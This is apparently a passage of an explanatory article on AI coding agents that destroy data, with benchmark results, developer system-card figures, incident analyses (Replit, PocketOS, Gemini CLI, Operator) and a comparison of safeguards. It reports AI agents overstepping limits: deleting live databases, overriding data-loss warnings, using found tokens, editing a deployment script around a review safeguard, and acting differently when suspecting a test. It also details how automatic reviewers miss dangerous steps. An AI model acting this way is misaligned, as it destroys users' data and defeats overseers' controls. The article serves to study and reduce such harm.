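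*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies "harmful success", in which an agent completes the task but does damage along the way. A user who sees the right result may never notice the damage. In one example, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent achieves this by emptying the source file after copying it, which the user had not asked for.

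The benchmark contains 150 such tasks. Four models that Chen and colleagues had not used to build the benchmark completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but in 58.2% of all runs they completed the task and also caused the harm. This second rate ranged from 50.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

These figures depend heavily on how Chen and colleagues chose the tasks. They began with 200 ordinary requests and had a model reword each one slightly, making it vaguer or giving the agent more discretion. The same model wrote an automatic check for a harm that might follow. A weaker agent then attempted the task, which was kept only if the agent both completed it and caused the harm. The rewording model had up to five tries. The 58.2% therefore measures how often stronger models repeat mistakes that weaker ones have already made, rather than how often they cause harm in everyday work.

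The checks are also imperfect. Three people reviewed a sample of 25 tasks and, by majority vote, judged 84% of them valid. The checks cannot distinguish mild harm from severe harm. In the two-file example, the text survives in the merged file, but the run counts the same as if all the text had been lost. But each task checks for only one harm, so an agent could pass while damaging something else.

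During the search for suitable tasks, when GPT-5.5 did the rewording, its first attempt led the weaker agent into harmful success 21.1% of the time. This result matters more for ordinary users because small, natural-sounding changes to a request were often enough.

### What the developers measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, scores destructive actions separately. OpenAI gave its models ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales applications. Every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is written instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval.

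| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Even the older model seldom destroyed anything, but without the policy it made unauthorised transactions in over a third of the relevant tests. A benchmark that measured only data loss would have missed most of these problems. The zeros for Astra are encouraging but do not mean that it never destroys anything. Zero failures in 300 attempts, for example, would still be consistent with a true failure rate of 1%. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

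Anthropic has reported that Claude Mythos 5, a model it released in 2026, sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". According to Anthropic, analyses of the model's internal workings indicate that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. If that is right, some destructive actions are not simple mistakes about what the user wanted or what a command would do.

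OpenAI also ran a test much closer to everyday use. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to Codex, had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each redo the final turn, and used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. A monitoring model then flagged serious misbehaviour of any kind, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. It flagged Sol 73 times (0.135% of tasks) and Astra 34 times (0.063%).

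Several of Astra's flags resemble the incidents described earlier. In one, a safeguard allowed only reviewed code from the main branch to reach the live system, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. In another, it found a service's secret token while investigating duplicate notifications and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol, although it had fewer serious flags overall. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This suspicion might have made Astra behave better than it would in real work. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra's advantage remained.

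GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm in about half of the VeriHarm-Bench tasks, took destructive actions in 2.9% of OpenAI's workplace tests and received a serious flag in about one in 740 tasks from ordinary work. The definitions of harm differ, but most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. The last figure is the best guide to everyday use, at least among software engineers at an AI company. It is low for any single task, but a company running 10,000 such tasks a day could expect about 13 serious flags daily with Sol or six with Astra.

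## Safeguards and what each would have prevented

Replit had built or announced most of its remedies before its agent deleted Lemkin's database. In May 2025 it launched App History, which saved a project's code and database together and could restore both. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) explained the feature for Neon, which then hosted Replit's databases. Replit added previews of earlier checkpoints the same month (Replit, 2025). By then it had also said it was introducing separate development and production databases, according to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs. Two months later, Lemkin's app still used one database for both development and production.

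After the deletion, Replit released the separation as a beta. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes it as covering new apps, and Lemkin understood that Replit would move existing apps over automatically. Replit also gave its agent the promised access to the company's documentation. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) lists a planning mode as still planned, and Replit later released it as Plan Mode. According to the announcement, which the aggregator PulseAugur excerpts, the mode offers discussion and task outlines without changing the code.

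Lemkin welcomed these safeguards but objected in SaaStr that they still would not enforce a code freeze. Planning mode would have let him keep asking questions without changing the code, but for even one small repair he would have had to return to the mode in which the agent can change everything. Enforcing a freeze requires software that blocks every change the agent attempts, and Cursor's Plan Mode bug shows that even a read-only mode can fail to do this.

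### Separate environments

Replit's agent can now change only the development database, according to Replit's *Development and production*. The agent reads live data through a read-only copy. In its sessions, the `DATABASE_URL` setting, which determines the database a program connects to, always points to the development database. If the agent ran `npm run db:push` today, it could empty that database but not the live one.

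Replit's separation of development and production databases leaves some routes to live data. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies any changes in the development database's structure to the production database. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but a user who renames a column without confirming the rename loses the column's contents. The separation also does not cover outside databases that an app may use, such as one at Supabase.

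Replit creates the production database only when the user publishes the app, so the agent can delete any records kept in an unpublished one. The Stack's quibble about the word "production" therefore has some practical importance. If Lemkin had not yet published his app, today's separation would not have protected his records.

Separating databases achieves little unless the credentials are separate too. PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, but its agent got out of it by finding a token that worked everywhere.

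### Rollback and its gaps

Neon can restore old data quickly because it uses copy-on-write storage. When a program changes a record, Neon writes the new version elsewhere and keeps the old one, typically for up to seven days. To restore an earlier state, Neon creates a branch, a second database that points to the data as it stood at the chosen time. The branch shares the old data and stores only later changes, so if a program alters 50 MB of a 10 GB database, the branch takes up roughly 50 MB. In a rollback, Replit makes the branch the current database.

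This system treats a mass deletion like any other change and keeps the deleted rows in storage for the full seven days, which is very probably why Lemkin's rollback worked.

Since December 2025, Replit has put new development databases on its own infrastructure. It has also changed what a rollback covers. According to an earlier version of Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback did not restore the database unless the user selected an extra option. Under the current *Data recovery* documentation, a rollback always restores the code and the development database together and never affects production.

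Production data must be restored separately, and by default users can restore it to any second within the past seven days. They can shorten that period to six hours or turn the history off. After a restore, they cannot return to a later state, and Replit warns on a help page that a restore affects the whole database and may replace newer data. If an agent deleted one table on Monday and customers kept placing orders until Wednesday, restoring the database to its state just before the deletion would bring back the table but erase those orders.

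Coding agents that work on a user's own computer also keep checkpoints of files, but these have larger gaps. Claude Code saves the state of the code before each user prompt, but Anthropic warns that it tracks only changes made with its file-editing tools, not those made by shell commands. A copy of the documentation at Claude Almanac gives `rm`, `mv` and `cp` as examples, which delete, move and copy files. Restoring a checkpoint therefore cannot reverse the commands most likely to destroy a folder. Claude Code also misses most edits by subagents, the helper agents to which it hands parts of a job, and skips linked files when restoring.

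Gemini CLI has a similar feature. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, it takes a snapshot of all project files when the user approves a tool such as `write_file` or `replace`. Gupta lost his files to a shell command, so this feature might not have taken a snapshot at the right time. An ordinary backup would have saved them.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed `volumeDelete` so that deleted volumes stay recoverable for 48 hours, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May. Abdelwahab adds that the company now also delays deleting the backups. With this change, Crane could have recovered the PocketOS volume without losing a weekend, and the customer who lost a volume on 13 April could have recovered it if they had noticed within two days.

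### Written instructions and warnings

After losing his database, Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions a vendor gives a model, are "advisory, not enforcing". He is right that they guarantee nothing, though they do change how often agents misbehave. The confirmation policy in OpenAI's workplace tests cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. That is a large improvement for a few paragraphs of text, but the remaining fifth is too many to rely on the policy alone.

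Warnings inside software can increase the risk of data loss. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) traces most agent-caused data loss to a few commands that manage a database's structure. Madden works on Prisma, the tool Claude Opus 5 was using when it emptied a live database two days before the article appeared. Older versions of Prisma suggested `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes the database, whenever the database was in a state they could not handle. The `db:push` script that Replit's agent said it ran probably used another command, such as `prisma db push` or `drizzle-kit push --force`.

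These commands warn the user, but when a program runs them without a person at the keyboard, the error message includes the option that overrides the warning, such as `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to make the command succeed can then use that option. Madden cites a case in which a request for one new database field ended with 87 deleted tables.

Prisma stopped offering resets in version 6.5, and from version 6.15 it refused to run the most destructive commands for any agent it detected until a person consented. Version 8 has no reset command. It also needs no shadow database, so nobody can supply the wrong address for one. Before changing anything, each migration checks that the database is in the exact state the migration was written for.

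An agent can still add `-y` to Prisma's new update command to approve deleting a table, although the option now covers only the deletions in the current plan. Madden also concedes that no tool can restrain a process that has the production password, because the process can connect to the database directly.

### Permission prompts and automatic reviewers

A permission prompt stops a bad step only if the user reads it. Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment described in the second article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it.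 Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

The testers had none of their own data at stake, and people guarding their own databases might do better. Anthropic also had a product to promote, auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands in the user's place. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August.

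Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project freely. The reviewing model checks most other actions quickly, then checks any it flags again more slowly. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. When it blocks a command, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer alternative. It should, for example, block an agent from searching through files for spare access tokens after a login fails, which is close to what the PocketOS agent did.

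The reviewer missed about nine (17%) of 52 dangerous steps that agents had attempted in real work at Anthropic. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite a project's shared history.

The reviewer doesn't receive the results of commands either, because those might contain text planted by an attacker. In Gupta's case it would have received the commands to create a folder and move files into it, both of which he had requested, but no indication that the first had failed. Gupta himself would probably have approved the move, because he also would not have known about the failure.

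Operator should have asked Fowler for approval before buying eggs, but no request appeared. Software can make this step compulsory. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always needs approval to call an outside tool that is labelled as destructive. This protection depends on whoever labels the tool doing so correctly.

### Sandboxes and restricted credentials

A sandbox doesn't depend on the judgement of the model or the user. On a user's own computer, the operating system lets Codex write only inside the current project and temporary folders, and blocks network access by default. Codex also cannot change a project's Git history. That rule would probably have saved the repository that Claude Code's clean-up script damaged in September 2026. The user who lost 700 GB must have been running Codex without a working sandbox, either by choice or because of a fault.

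But a sandbox has to let the agent do its job. Gupta wanted his files in a new folder next to the old one, so a sandbox around the old folder would have blocked the task unless he made an exception. By May 2025, Replit was sandboxing its agent to protect key files. This didn't protect Lemkin's records, because the agent reached them through a database connection it was supposed to have. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and network access weakens the isolation.

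OpenAI internally combines the sandbox with lists of allowed websites and commands, which administrators can stop staff from overriding (OpenAI, 2026). It also records prompts, approvals and the results of commands. Such a log doesn't prevent destructive actions, but it would have established what Replit's agent did.

Restricted credentials limit what an agent can do once it is outside the sandbox. The main tokens on Abdelwahab's list restrict where a program may act, but not which operations it may perform. If the web domains Crane was managing belonged to the live service, a token limited to the production environment could apparently still have deleted the production volume. Crane was right to ask for tokens that are also restricted by operation, so that a token for managing domains can do nothing else. Railway does offer fine-grained permissions through OAuth, a login system meant for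 third-party apps.

### The four cases compared

The table shows what each safeguard would probably have done if it had been in place and working. In Gupta's case, a separate environment means a copy of his folder.

| Safeguard | Replit | Gemini CLI | Operator | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Neither | Neither | Perhaps prevented | Neither |
| Permission prompt | Perhaps prevented | Neither | Prevented | Perhaps prevented |
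| Sandbox | Neither | Neither | Neither | Perhaps prevented |
| Restricted credentials | Prevented | Neither | Prevented | Prevented |
| Separate environment | Prevented | Prevented | Neither | Neither |
| Rollback or backup | Undone | Undone | Neither | Undone |

Lemkin would have refused a database command during a freeze if he had read the prompt. Crane might have refused, but the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so he would have had to know or check which volume it was. A sandbox would have helped Crane only if it blocked Railway's address, which an agent working on Railway's servers may well have needed. Restricted credentials would have given Lemkin's agent read-only access during the freeze and Fowler's agent a shopping account without a stored card. None of the safeguards in the last row could have cancelled a grocery delivery.

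### Who should have prevented the damage

Some users blame themselves for an agent's destructive actions. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how engineer Alexey Grigorev's Claude Code agent destroyed a live website and a database holding years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the software to misidentify which systems were real. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both plan and carry out the changes.

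If users are responsible, vendors need only provide good settings and explain them. That may be reasonable for a professional engineer like Grigorev, but it is a poor fit for Replit, which sells to people who may never have heard of a development database. Lemkin partly blamed himself for not realising that he had only one database, but nothing about the product would have led a beginner to ask.

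Madden blames vendors and calls these losses "tool failures". Masad took much the same view when he said the deletion should never have been possible. On this view, default settings should keep agents away from live data and make deletions reversible, and removing these protections should take deliberate effort from the user. Amazon blamed "user error" for an outage involving its coding tool Kiro, but it came close to this view after a later failure, when it said its systems had let a user's error have "broader impact than it should have".

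Others hold that the model should have obeyed its instructions. Crane quoted the agent's confession at length but left the model's responsibility for another article, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The safeguards here would be better training and testing, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that these work. But obedience would not have saved Gupta's files, because the agent was trying to do what he had asked.

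The case against vendors is the strongest of the three on access and defaults. Railway's 48-hour delay protects every customer, including those who never read the documentation, while a careful user protects only their own company. Users still have reason to keep a backup with a different provider, since Crane relied on Railway for both his data and his backups.

### What caution costs

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that when auto mode launched, Claude Code's default settings asked for approval before every file write and shell command. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Stricter approval rules can therefore leave people less protected than milder ones, because many users avoid them.

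Automatic review takes less time, but reducing its false alarms can make it miss more dangerous actions. The quick first stage of Anthropic's reviewer wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, which would mean 85 interruptions in a session of 1,000 harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%, or four interruptions, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, the batches of code that programmers submit for review, though teams that adopt it early may have been faster anyway.

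Separate databases, narrow tokens and delayed deletion take some effort to set up and some money for storage, but they rarely interrupt anyone. With them in place, agents need to prompt users only for the few steps that no other safeguard can make safe. Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and only 3% of individual permission requests, though some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.
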